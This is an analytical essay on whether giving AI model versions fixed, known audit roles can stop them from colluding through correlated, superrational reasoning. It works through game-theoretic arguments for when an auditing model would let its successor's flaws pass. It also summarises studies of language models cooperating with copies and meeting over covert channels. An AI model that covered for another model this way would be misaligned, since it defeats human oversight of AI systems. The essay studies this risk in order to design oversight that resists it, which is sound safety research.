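# Can known asymmetric roles between model versions prevent superrational collusion?

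## What is superrational collusion, and why might model versions engage in it?

Superrational collusion is cooperation between AI systems, against the wishes of the people who oversee them, that depends on the systems reasoning alike. The systems exchange no messages and have no enforceable agreement. The idea draws on *superrationality*, a game theory argument from the 1980s that two players who think the same way should cooperate even if they meet only once, because whatever leads one to cooperate will lead the other to cooperate too. More recently, AI developers have begun using one model to check another, often its own successor. If the argument holds for such a pair, the checker may have a reason to let the successor's faults pass.

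One proposed remedy is to give every model version a fixed place in a hierarchy that all of them know. A version that checks another and the version it checks would then be in different positions, so a version that reasons "the other is in my position and will do as I do" would be starting from a false premise. Whether this prevents collusion depends on what the argument for cooperation requires.

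### The prisoner's dilemma

The idea of superrational collusion starts from the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for this game. They tested it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects held in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

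Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and usually replace the prison terms with rewards. The dollar amounts below come from *Metamagical Themas* by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **I defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, I get $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, I get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it is better for me whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so if we both follow this reasoning, we get $1 each, when we could have had $3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only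 their own move.

The game is *symmetric*: it stays the same when the players swap places.

### Hofstadter's argument for cooperating

Hofstadter found this analysis hard to accept, and in a June 1983 column for *Scientific American* he reported how twenty friends responded to the problem. Each had to send him one letter, C or D, as their move against each of the other nineteen. Everyone would earn $57 if all twenty chose C, but only $19 if all chose D. The friends played once, could not consult one another, and were supposed to think only of their own winnings.

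Hofstadter argued that if there is a rational answer, it must be the same for every rational player, because a valid argument is valid for all of them. Rational players will therefore all choose C or all choose D. They get $57 each if they all choose C and only $19 each if they all choose D, so he concluded that a rational player chooses C.

A player's choice is evidence about what the others chose but does not influence them, though to many readers this sounds like magic. Hofstadter explained it with a division problem. If a schoolgirl on one coast and a schoolboy on the other each divide 507 by 13, both will get 39 without either influencing the other. Suppose the girl first writes 49, then finds her mistake. Correcting it changes her belief about the boy's answer, but not the answer itself. Similarly, a player who moves from D to C after further thought has learned something about what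 the others, who think as she does, have probably chosen.

Hofstadter called a group of reasoners *superrational* if they are all rational, all count on one another to be rational, all count on one another to count on this, and so on without end. He also checked whether such players might do better by choosing at random. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises steadily from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1, so they should always cooperate.

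Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected. They made $43 each, while the six cooperators made $15 each. Even among the six, one had flipped a coin and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The argument failed to predict what clever people do, but it was about ideal reasoners, so this result cannot refute it.

In the formal account given in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017), superrational players consider only the diagonal of the payoff table, where everyone makes the same choice, and pick the entry with the highest payoff. This requires a symmetric game, because otherwise "the same choice" may have no meaning, and the best entry for one player may not be the best for another. Game theorists have proposed extensions to asymmetric games. Hofstadter held that the players must recognise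 the dilemma as symmetric, and he considered this recognition the key to the argument.

### Playing against a twin

In the clearest case, a player faces an exact copy of herself. If both copies decide deterministically and in identical circumstances, they must make the same choice, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends this reasoning to opponents who are merely similar, such as a near-copy who has forgotten a childhood memory or reads the rules in a different font. Oesterheld argues that as long as such differences do not affect the players' reasoning, one player's choice remains strong evidence about the other's.

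Hofstadter's players expect to agree because they are all rational and there is one rational answer, while Oesterheld's expect to agree because they think alike, whether or not they think well. Oesterheld's version is more useful for AI models because we can tell that two models had nearly the same training without first settling what perfect rationality is.

Decision theorists disagree about what to do with evidence of this kind. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells a player to choose the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act indicates about the world, including what others have done. Write P(C|D) for the probability that the other player cooperates given that I defect, and likewise for the other combinations. With the payoffs above, EDT compares

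- cooperating: 3 × P(C|C) + 0 × P(D|C)
- defecting: 5 × P(C|D) + 1 × P(D|D)

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as I do with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3*q* and defecting 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%, and *q* is well above that for an exact twin.

The result depends on the *correlation gap*, P(C|C) − P(C|D), which is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if I cooperate than if I defect. The gap is 1 for a perfect twin and 0 for a stranger whose decision is independent of mine. In this example, cooperation needs a gap of 3/7, about 0.43.

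*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ignores all of that and counts only what an act causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the principle that one should aim at good outcomes, not at signs of them. My choice does not cause my twin's. Whatever she does, I get one or two dollars more by defecting, so I defect, and so does she.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that it is rational to defect however alike the two partners are, and however certain they may be of deciding alike. He also showed that an evidential reasoner would disagree even if the partners were only slightly alike. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the *other* leaves the thousand alone. Leaving it costs a thousand for certain, but for an evidential reasoner it also raises the chance of the million by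 the correlation gap. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, a gap of just over 0.001 is enough to make leaving it worthwhile. In Lewis's terms, one partner has to be right as a guide to the other only about 50.05% of the time.

The dispute is still open. Oesterheld sides against CDT, but he reports a survey of professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about a predictor, which Lewis showed to be the same problem in a different form) in which about 30% gave the causal answer and 20% the evidential one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that reasons well will favor either theory. Oesterheld also points out that even a CDT agent would have reason to commit all its copies to cooperating if it could bind itself before it was copied, because its choice at that point would cause theirs.

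### How models come to check their successors

AI development routinely produces models that reason almost identically, which is rare among people, and several plans for keeping AI safe would have these models work on each other.

The plans start from a shortage of qualified judges. To train a model, developers need some way of telling good output from bad, and for tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network no single person can judge the output well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* as a way round this. It runs in a loop:

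1. A human expert takes a hard question and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Several copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The expert and the copies together should do better than one copy alone.
4. The developers train the model to give, by itself, the answers that this team gave. The improved model then takes over as the assistant, and the loop starts again.

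At first the model answers at random and the human does all the work, but later the human mostly coordinates. In the design that Christiano and colleagues tested, a second model learns to imitate the human's part, so much of the training data comes from models alone. They expected that a sophisticated enough model might even take over choosing the subquestions. Their experiments were small (composing permutations, finding distances in a graph) and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The scheme is relevant here because copies of the current model supply a growing share of the judgement that shapes the next one.

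Other schemes check each model before trusting it to oversee another. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which, once it has passed, becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analysed this process mathematically. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had language models play four games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" trying to get past it, and rated the players' strength with Elo points, as in chess. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated that the whole process would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in computer code.

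Those odds assume that the guards are trying. Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents in a debate might work together to deceive the judge, but they treat that possibility as out of scope. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, describes this as a weakness of several safety methods, including scalable oversight, which rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another and may fall short if the systems learn to collude unnoticed.

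Increasing capability in smaller steps narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it oversees, which makes each check easier. But successive models are then also likely to reason more alike, and the superrational argument for collusion depends on that similarity.

### Three routes to collusion

An overseer can let a fault through without colluding. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models' mistakes overlap, and found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge with the same blind spots as the model it judges will miss faults without meaning to hide them, though from outside this can look just like a cover-up.

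When an overseer sees a fault in the model it is checking and lets it pass, the simplest explanation is that the two have the same goals. If both want a certain trait to survive the next round of training, the overseer protects its successor for the same reason it would protect itself. It doesn't need to treat its decision as evidence of what other versions will decide, so a causal decision theorist would do the same. Near-copies may well share goals, but being copies doesn't guarantee it. The players in Oesterheld's thought experiments each care about their own bank balance, and two atom-for-atom duplicates who each want money in their own account want different things. Where models do share goals about the world, a fixed hierarchy doesn't remove the motive to protect a successor, because the higher-ranked overseer still wants what its successor wants.

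Agents can also collude by communicating and making deals. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents playing a bluffing game called *Liar's Bar*, in which two of them could use a secret channel. Over 31 games, the pair sent each other 1,869 messages, forming pacts and choosing players outside the alliance to target. Repeated interaction can also support collusion, because an agent that does a favour now can receive one later. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Oesterheld said that the one-shot dilemma has a single equilibrium, and that repetition or some means of enforcement adds others.

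Some cases on this route resemble superrationality. *Proof of Collusion* describes agents that read each other's source code and cooperate based on what they can prove about it, using Löb's theorem, a result in logic. These agents need not be similar in design or goals, but they do need access to the code, so their cooperation depends more on inspection than on likeness. Likeness can also help copies find a channel. In the experiment in *More than Independent* (2026), copies of one model took a quiz, each with some of the answers in private notes. Anyone taking the quiz could edit a wiki, but two copies could meet there only by choosing the same page title. The instructions never mentioned that the other players were copies, but the copies could meet without arranging to because copies of one model find the same titles natural. The obvious defence against all of this is to close or monitor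 the channels.

The remaining possibility is *correlated reasoning*, the basis of superrational collusion. The overseer is lenient because it believes that other versions reason as it does and so will be lenient if it is. It has goals of its own, but no way to communicate with the other versions and no future dealings with them to protect.

Some language models do reason superrationally, at least in simple games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest defected essentially every time. When it gave the two players a similarity score of 100%, six of the nine cooperated every time, often giving superrational reasons in their written reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker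 it could not influence, much as Lewis would have. These games were symmetric and the prompt stated the similarity outright, so they were very different from an audit. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss the worry as purely theoretical. Oesterheld wrote in 2017 that the conditions for superrationality are usually absent on Earth, but as Kundu and colleagues observe, AI agents may run on the same model.

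Known, unequal roles are a proposed remedy for this last route alone.

### The running example

Suppose humans audit version 1 of a model, version 1 audits version 2, and in general version *k* audits version *k* + 1. Each auditor has found a real flaw in the version it audits and can either *report* the flaw, as the designers want, or be *lenient* and let it pass.

| Choice of version *k* | Payoff to version *k* | Payoff to version *k* + 1 |
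|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −2 | +5 |
| Report | 0 | 0 |

The 5 might stand for escaping a round of corrective training, and the 2 for the risk that humans catch the auditor covering up, but the argument depends only on the numbers. In prisoner's dilemma terms, leniency is cooperation and reporting is defection, so the designers hope for defection.

Each version ranks outcomes only by the payoff in its own column. This rules out the first route. An auditor that counted its successor's gain as its own would add −2 and 5, get 3, and be lenient without any superrational reasoning. The versions also cannot send messages, read one another's code or strike bargains. Multiple copies of a version count as a single player.

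A version's position is *fixed* if the designers assign its number and the version cannot change it. For example, version 4 will never audit version 3. Positions are *mutually known* if every version knows its own number and the options and payoffs at every position in the chain, knows that the others know all this, and so on, as with the mutual reliance among Hofstadter's players. A version does not know for certain how the others choose.

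If two versions audited *each other* on these terms, they would face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 3 if both were lenient and 0 if both reported. If only one was lenient, it would get −2 and the other would get 5. In the chain, version *k* can give 5 to version *k* + 1, but version *k* + 1 can't give anything back. Any leniency that version *k* receives must come from version *k* − 1, a closely related model with a different version number and a different auditor.

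## Does the argument for cooperation need a symmetric game?

Hofstadter's version of the argument needs a symmetric game, so unequal roles are a defence against it. Other writers have since developed versions that apply to unequal players, and unequal roles alone don't block these. Each version makes its own assumptions about what the agents believe or can do.

### What symmetry does in Hofstadter's argument

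Hofstadter's players consider only the outcomes in which they all make the same choice, because they all face the same problem and so expect to give the same answer. If their payoffs differed, they would face different problems even with the same options, and sound reasoning might lead one to cooperate and another to defect.

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, turned this into formal definitions. They call an action *superrationally justifiable* if everyone taking it gives each player at least as much as everyone taking any other action would. The definition assumes that the players have the same list of actions, but that does not guarantee that a justifiable action exists. In the Battle of the Sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.

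| | Other: boxing | Other: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The row player wants both to choose boxing and the column player wants both to choose ballet, so neither action is justifiable. Choosing at random doesn't help. If each goes to the boxing with probability *p*, the row player expects 1 − 2*p* + 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 1, and the column player expects 2 − 4*p* + 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3 as the best probabilities. These are actually the worst ones, but their conclusion that the players disagree still holds.)

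In another of their examples, the players do agree on the best diagonal cell, which gives them 1 each, but a cell off the diagonal would give them 2 each. Insisting on matching would therefore halve their payoffs.

Tohmé and Viglizzo restrict superrationality to symmetric games. In an asymmetric game, two actions may have the same name but very different consequences for the players who take them, so there is little reason to care whether the names match. In a symmetric game, players who take the same action always get the same payoff, so the shared action that is best for one player is best for all. At least one such action always exists if the number of actions is finite.

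Tohmé and Viglizzo also asked what superrational players would have to believe. In game theory, a player's *type* is a full description of her beliefs, including her beliefs about what the others believe. A player with a *superrational type* is certain that everyone else has the same type and that they will all take the same justifiable action. These beliefs aren't enough for cooperation, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate in Hofstadter's game still gets $5 by defecting and only $3 by cooperating. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore added a rule that a player of this type takes the action she expects from the others. With this rule, and only one justifiable action, everyone cooperates. But the result depends mostly on this rule, and a player who simply maximises her payoff given fixed beliefs has no reason to follow it. The evidential argument doesn't need the rule, because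 an evidential reasoner's expectation about the other player changes with her own choice.

### Unequal positions and unlike players

It is easy to confuse an asymmetric game with a game between dissimilar players, but either can occur without the other.

| | Players who reason alike | Players who reason differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric game** | A prisoner's dilemma against a twin | A prisoner's dilemma against a stranger |
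| **Asymmetric game** | Copies of one model with different jobs | A buyer and a seller who have just met |

Assigning different roles to model versions changes their options and payoffs but not the models themselves. The roles may still make the versions' decisions less alike, because agents that reason the same way can reach different conclusions from different starting points. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens in real models.

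Tohmé and Viglizzo allow two players to have entirely different sets of possible types, as long as the types can be paired so that paired types hold matching beliefs and expect matching actions. Superrational cooperation still follows, but their result requires a symmetric game. An audit chain has very similar players in unequal positions, so the result does not cover it.

Some asymmetries are only a matter of labels. *Similarity as an extension of symmetry and its application to superrationality* (2021) treats two players as *similar* if swapping them and renaming their actions can leave the payoffs unchanged. The couple in the Battle of the Sexes are similar in this sense, because the payoff table stays the same if they trade places and "boxing" and "ballet" trade names. Each of them is in effect choosing between "my favourite" and "your favourite".

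Relabelling shows that the two are in equivalent positions, but it doesn't ensure that they meet. If both reason alike, they go to different events whether they choose their own favourite or give way. The solution in the 2021 paper is to consider only outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and give each the same probability. The couple then go to the boxing together half the time and to the ballet together the other half, for an expected payoff of 1.5 each. To do this, they need a coin that both can see. If they toss separate coins, they meet only half the time and expect 0.75 each.

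So different job descriptions don't by themselves make an oversight game asymmetric. Suppose one auditor can be lenient by closing a ticket and another by leaving a line out of a report. If the payoffs are the same, renaming the actions makes the game symmetric. To make it asymmetric, the designers have to change how much the versions can help one another or what they give up by helping.

### Correlation with unequal stakes

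The evidential argument from the twin case needs only a small change to cover unequal players. Suppose that cooperating costs me *c* whatever the other player does, and that the other player's cooperation is worth *b* to me. EDT then compares

- cooperating: *b* × P(C|C) − *c*
- defecting: *b* × P(C|D)

Cooperating is better when *b* × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] is greater than *c*. The expression in square brackets is the correlation gap, so the condition is

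*b* > *c* / (correlation gap)

If the players can do each other equal favours, *b* is also the benefit of my cooperation to the other player. I should then cooperate when *b* exceeds my cost divided by the gap.

If an opponent makes the same choice as I do 80% of the time, P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2. The gap is 0.6, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 1.67 times the cost. Suppose two versions audit each other with the running example's payoffs, where leniency costs 2 and is worth 5 to the version that receives it. The benefit is 2.5 times the cost, so both choose leniency: each version's expected payoff is −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2 from leniency and 0.2 × 5 = 1 from reporting. If their choices matched only 65% of the time, the gap would be 0.3, the benefit would have to exceed 6.67, and both would report. The break-even point is a 70% match.

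The argument doesn't need a symmetric game, because the derivation doesn't depend on the other player's payoffs or on her having the same options as I do. "C" can stand for different actions for each of us, as long as my taking mine makes it more likely that she takes hers. I do need to benefit from her cooperation, because if *b* is zero, no gap is large enough.

Unequal stakes can still hinder cooperation. Suppose that two versions audit each other, but humans watch the newer one more closely, so being lenient lowers the older version's payoff by 2 and the newer version's by 4. Each gains 5 if the other is lenient. The older version's payoff is listed first.

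| | Newer: lenient | Newer: report |
|---|---|---|
| **Older: lenient** | 3, 1 | −2, 5 |
| **Older: report** | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

The older version favours leniency only if the gap is more than 0.4, and the newer one only if it is more than 0.8. If both start out believing that the gap is 0.6, the older version favours leniency and the newer one favours reporting. But the older version can also do the newer version's calculation. Once it concludes that the newer version will report in any case, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the newer version will do, so the gap falls to zero and it reports too. Cooperation therefore requires the gap to exceed both thresholds, and in practice the version with more to lose decides whether the pair cooperates. In this example the roles prevent collusion even though both versions reason in exactly the same way, because the same calculation gives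 different answers when the payoffs differ.

The gaps may also differ. For example, there might be a 50% chance that both versions are lenient, a 25% chance that both report, and a 25% chance that only the newer one is lenient. The newer version is then always lenient when the older one is, and lenient half the time when the older one reports, so the older version's gap is 0.5. The older version is lenient two-thirds of the time when the newer one is, and never when the newer one reports, so the newer version's gap is 0.67. A single measure of how similar two models are would not show this difference.

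The argument also requires that a player's own choice give her new evidence about what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who handles the replies in one of Hofstadter's games and tells a player that 18 of the 19 others will almost certainly defect. Her own decision is then weak evidence by comparison, and the correlation no longer gives her a reason to cooperate. Knowledge of roles can have a similar effect. An auditor that knows what its counterpart can do and stands to lose may be able to predict its behavior directly, and the better that prediction is, the less the auditor learns from its own choice.

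### Dependency equilibria

In the unequal audit, the older version's belief about the newer one had to be consistent with what the newer one would do for its own reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built this requirement into his *dependency equilibrium*. The players share one probability distribution over all combinations of actions, and every action with nonzero probability must be the best choice for the player who takes it, given what taking it indicates about the others' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's action is best with the others' actions held fixed.

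If the players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero and P(C|D) is undefined. Spohn avoids this problem by using a sequence of beliefs that give every action a positive probability but approach certainty. In Hofstadter's game, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 1 − *ε* and both defect with probability *ε*. A player who cooperates expects $3 and a player who defects expects $1, however small *ε* is. In the limit, both players are certain to cooperate, which is a dependency equilibrium.

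In game theory, a *folk theorem* is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, originally in repeated games. Spohn proved one for two-player games, where any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) extended this to any number of players, who may be unsure of one another's values and circumstances, and weakened the condition. The weaker condition involves a target outcome and a fallback, which is some way for each player to act, possibly at random. The target is a dependency equilibrium if no player could get more than her target payoff by any action while the others follow the fallback.

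The proof works by constructing suitable beliefs:

1. Give the target a probability of 1 − 1/*r* and the fallback a probability of 1/*r*, where *r* is a large number.
2. A player who takes her target action should expect the others to take theirs, almost for certain.
3. She would take a different action only if the fallback were in play. If she does take one, she should therefore expect the fallback from the others, and this gives her no more than the target would.
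4. As *r* grows, the probability of the target approaches 1.

(If the fallback also leaves out some of a player's actions, Treutlein adds a still smaller probability for those, again paired with the others' fallback.)

In the unequal audit, the target is leniency from both versions and the fallback is reporting from both. Each version expects the other to make the same choice it does, so the older version compares a payoff of 3 for leniency with 0 for reporting, and the newer one compares 1 with 0. Mutual leniency is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and the proof does not require equal stakes.

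This result shows only that there are consistent beliefs under which both versions would be lenient, not that actual models would hold those beliefs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual reporting qualifies as well. Treutlein considers it too restrictive to assume that all players share the same beliefs about one another's actions, unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings this about. He also proved that only Nash equilibria remain if the players treat their choices as independent, so the cooperation depends entirely on their treating those choices as correlated.

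Treutlein's model also separates an agent's situation from how it decides. He considers a population in which some agents share a decision procedure and the others choose independently of them. The more likely an agent's counterpart is to be one of the independent ones, the less the agent can expect in return for cooperating. Suppose each version in the unequal audit thinks it 70% likely that the other shares its procedure, and expects a perfect match if so. Being lenient then raises what it expects to gain from the other version by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. That is more than the 2 the older version gives up by being lenient, but less than the 4 the newer version gives up. The asymmetry can therefore prevent mutual leniency when the versions are unsure they match, even though both would gain from it if they were certain.

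### Perfect prediction

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) removes the symmetry requirement from Hofstadter's argument in a different way, by changing what players believe about choices they don't make. A causal decision theorist believes that if she had chosen differently, the other player's choice would have stayed the same. Hofstadter's players believe that if one of them had switched, the others would have made the same switch, which makes sense only if they have the same options. Fourny's players believe that if one of them had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it and responded rationally.

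More exactly, Fourny assumes that all players are rational in every possible world and correctly predict one another in every possible world. It is enough for the players to believe this, whether or not it is true. He calls the resulting outcome the *Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*. To find it, one removes cells from the payoff table in rounds:

1. For each of a player's actions, find the worst payoff it could bring her. The highest of these is the amount she can guarantee herself.
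2. Remove every cell in which some player gets less than she can guarantee herself. She would have foreseen that outcome and chosen differently.
3. Repeat with only the remaining cells, and ignore any action that has no cells left, until nothing more can be removed.

In Hofstadter's game, each player can guarantee herself $1 by defecting, so the procedure first eliminates the two outcomes in which one player gets nothing. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees $3 and defecting only $1, so the procedure then eliminates mutual defection. This leaves mutual cooperation, and no step uses the fact that the game is symmetric.

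Fourny also applies it to this asymmetric game, in which the row player chooses D, E or F and the column player chooses A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player's worst payoffs are 1 from D, 0 from E and 5 from F, so she can guarantee herself 5. The column player's worst payoffs are 0 from A, 2 from B and 3 from C, so he can guarantee himself 3. Only three cells give her at least 5 and him at least 3: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).

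In the next round, D can only lead to (6, 8), so it guarantees the row player 6, while F could leave her with 5. A guarantees the column player 8, compared with 5 for B and 6 for C. Only (6, 8) gives her at least 6 and him at least 8, so the equilibrium is D for the row player and A for the column player.

Both players do better under Fourny's solution than in the game's only Nash equilibrium, F and C, which gives them 5 and 6. But F gives the row player more than D whatever the column player does, and if he is going to choose A anyway, F would give her 7 instead of 6. She chooses D only because she believes that he would have foreseen F and would not have chosen A. A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, just as Lewis did in the case of two prisoners who think alike.

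Fourny proved that a game has at most one such equilibrium if no player is indifferent between two outcomes. While two or more cells remain, at least one player can guarantee herself more than the worst of her remaining payoffs, so the next round removes at least one cell. He also proved that the equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This is because an outcome that was better for everyone would also have survived every round.

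But a game may have no equilibrium under Fourny's method. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. They get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the method first eliminates the crash. Going straight can then only lead to the outcome worth 3, so each driver can "guarantee" himself 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the method eliminates all the remaining outcomes. Yet Chicken is a symmetric game, and under Hofstadter's rule both drivers should clearly swerve. So Fourny's method handles many asymmetric games but fails in some symmetric ones. He reports testing 12 million games with three actions per player by computer, of which 9 million had an equilibrium.

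The unequal audit has one. Each version can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by reporting, which removes the two outcomes where only one is lenient. Leniency then guarantees a payoff of 3 to the older version and 1 to the newer one, so both are lenient. The newer version's lower payoff makes no difference, because Fourny's method uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, and both versions rank them as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

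This indifference to the size of payoffs depends on the assumption that prediction never fails. If an auditor thinks its counterpart may have misjudged it, the auditor has to weigh what it would lose in that case against what it would gain otherwise, so the size of the payoffs matters again. Fourny's agents don't have to be similar, but each must believe that the others predict it perfectly, which is a strong assumption for a model to make about its successor.

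### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed another approach, called *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that chooses for her and can read the other player's program before it acts. A player in Hofstadter's game might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both cooperate. A player who submits a different program makes the other program defect and gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching.

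The players can submit identical programs even if their positions differ. In Fourny's asymmetric game, both could submit this program: "If the other program is the same as this one, play D as the row player or A as the column player. If not, play F as the row player or C as the column player." A row player who submitted something else would get at most 5 instead of 6, and a column player who did so would get at most 6 instead of 8.

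Tennenholtz's folk theorem generalises this. As Fourny summarises it, programs can support the *individually rational* outcomes in this way, meaning those that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself alone. In the asymmetric game, these are the three cells that survived the first round of elimination. Fourny's players then rule out two of them because they also reason about what everyone would have predicted if the choices had been different, whereas Tennenholtz's programs respond only to the code they read.

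Programs can support some outcomes in which both players earn less than they could. *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) describes programs that cooperate with a fixed probability when they recognise each other and defect against every other program. If that probability is 25%, two such programs earn an average of about $1.69 each in Hofstadter's game, when both could have earned $3. Still, neither player can do better by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

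Kosoy proposed ruling out such cases by limiting how many layers of threats the programs can build on one another, and by keeping only equilibria that survive small mistakes. Kosoy believed that this would leave mutual cooperation as the only solution to the prisoner's dilemma, but described the work as immature and said that the right goal for asymmetric games was unclear. In the comments, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if the two players' payoffs differed in size but not in order. Kosoy replied that the sizes matter, because cooperation fails if a player's payoff from mutual cooperation is less than the average of its payoffs as the only cooperator and as the only defector. The unequal audit passes this test, since mutual cooperation gives the older version 3, compared with an average of 1.5, and gives the newer version 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

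Agents of this kind need to be able to read each other's code and be assured that the program they read is the one that will act. The versions in the running example have neither the access nor the assurance. A test for identical code would also fail between successive versions of a real model, because training changes the parameters, but agents that rely on proofs about each other's code wouldn't need an exact match.

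### Does the same reasoning still lead to one answer?

Hofstadter's idea that reasoning is universal still applies in an asymmetric game, as long as the answer is a list of moves with one for each position. Players with different options can't all give the same answer to "What should I do?", but any two sound reasoners with the same information should agree on what each player should do. In Fourny's game, both players can carry out the whole elimination and conclude that the row player should choose D and the column player A. To reason this way, every player needs to know the options and payoffs at every position, and mutually known roles provide that information.

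In a symmetric game, such a list doesn't let a player exempt herself from cooperating, because no player has a better claim to an exemption than any other. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But a player called Dana has just as much reason to make an exception for Dana.

Roles make exemptions less arbitrary. In the unequal audit, both versions could consider the rule "be lenient, unless you would lose 4 by being lenient", which exempts only the newer version. But if both followed it, the older version would get −2, when it could get 0 by reporting. So the older version has no reason to accept the rule, even if the rule fits the difference between their roles.

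Requiring that everyone do at least as well as they could alone rules out the most one-sided arrangements, but it often leaves several others. In Fourny's game, the different approaches give these results:

| Approach | What the players need | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter's diagonal | The same options and payoffs | Not defined |
| Nash equilibrium | Rational choices, with the others' moves held fixed | (5, 6) |
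| Dependency equilibrium | A shared belief that links their choices | (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) all qualify |
| Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium | A belief that everyone would predict any choice correctly | (6, 8) |
| Program equilibrium | Readable code that is sure to act as written | (6, 8), (8, 5), (5, 6) |

The outcome (8, 5) is a dependency equilibrium even though the column player does worse there than in the Nash equilibrium. Suppose he believes that if he chose anything other than B, the row player would be choosing D half the time and E and F a quarter of the time each. He would then expect at most 4.25 from any other choice, which is less than the 5 he gets from B. Spohn's original theorem doesn't cover this case, but Treutlein's does.

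The row player's best outcome is (8, 5) and the column player's is (6, 8). Two copies of one model in these positions could agree on every step of the analysis and still not know which outcome to aim for, unless they shared a way of choosing between them.

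## What happens in a chain when every version knows its position?

In the unequal audit and in Fourny's game, each player could help the other. In an oversight chain, humans audit version 1, so no other version's leniency can help it. If every version knows its position, this one exception gives all of them a reason to report, however alike they are.

### The donation ladder

Oesterheld described a game with this structure, the *donation ladder*. A host writes to a long list of people who make decisions in similar ways and care only about their own money. Each can either keep $2 or have the host pay $5 to the next person on the list, though the last person has nobody to give to and the first can't receive a donation. The host doesn't tell anyone her position on the list.

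Ordinary reciprocity can't support giving here, even over many rounds, because nothing a participant does affects the people above her. But her choice is evidence about theirs. On a long list she almost certainly has a predecessor, who received the same letter and knows as little as she does. Her predecessor probably made the same choice she makes, so she can expect about $5 if she gives and only $2 if she keeps the $2. Oesterheld concludes that she should give.

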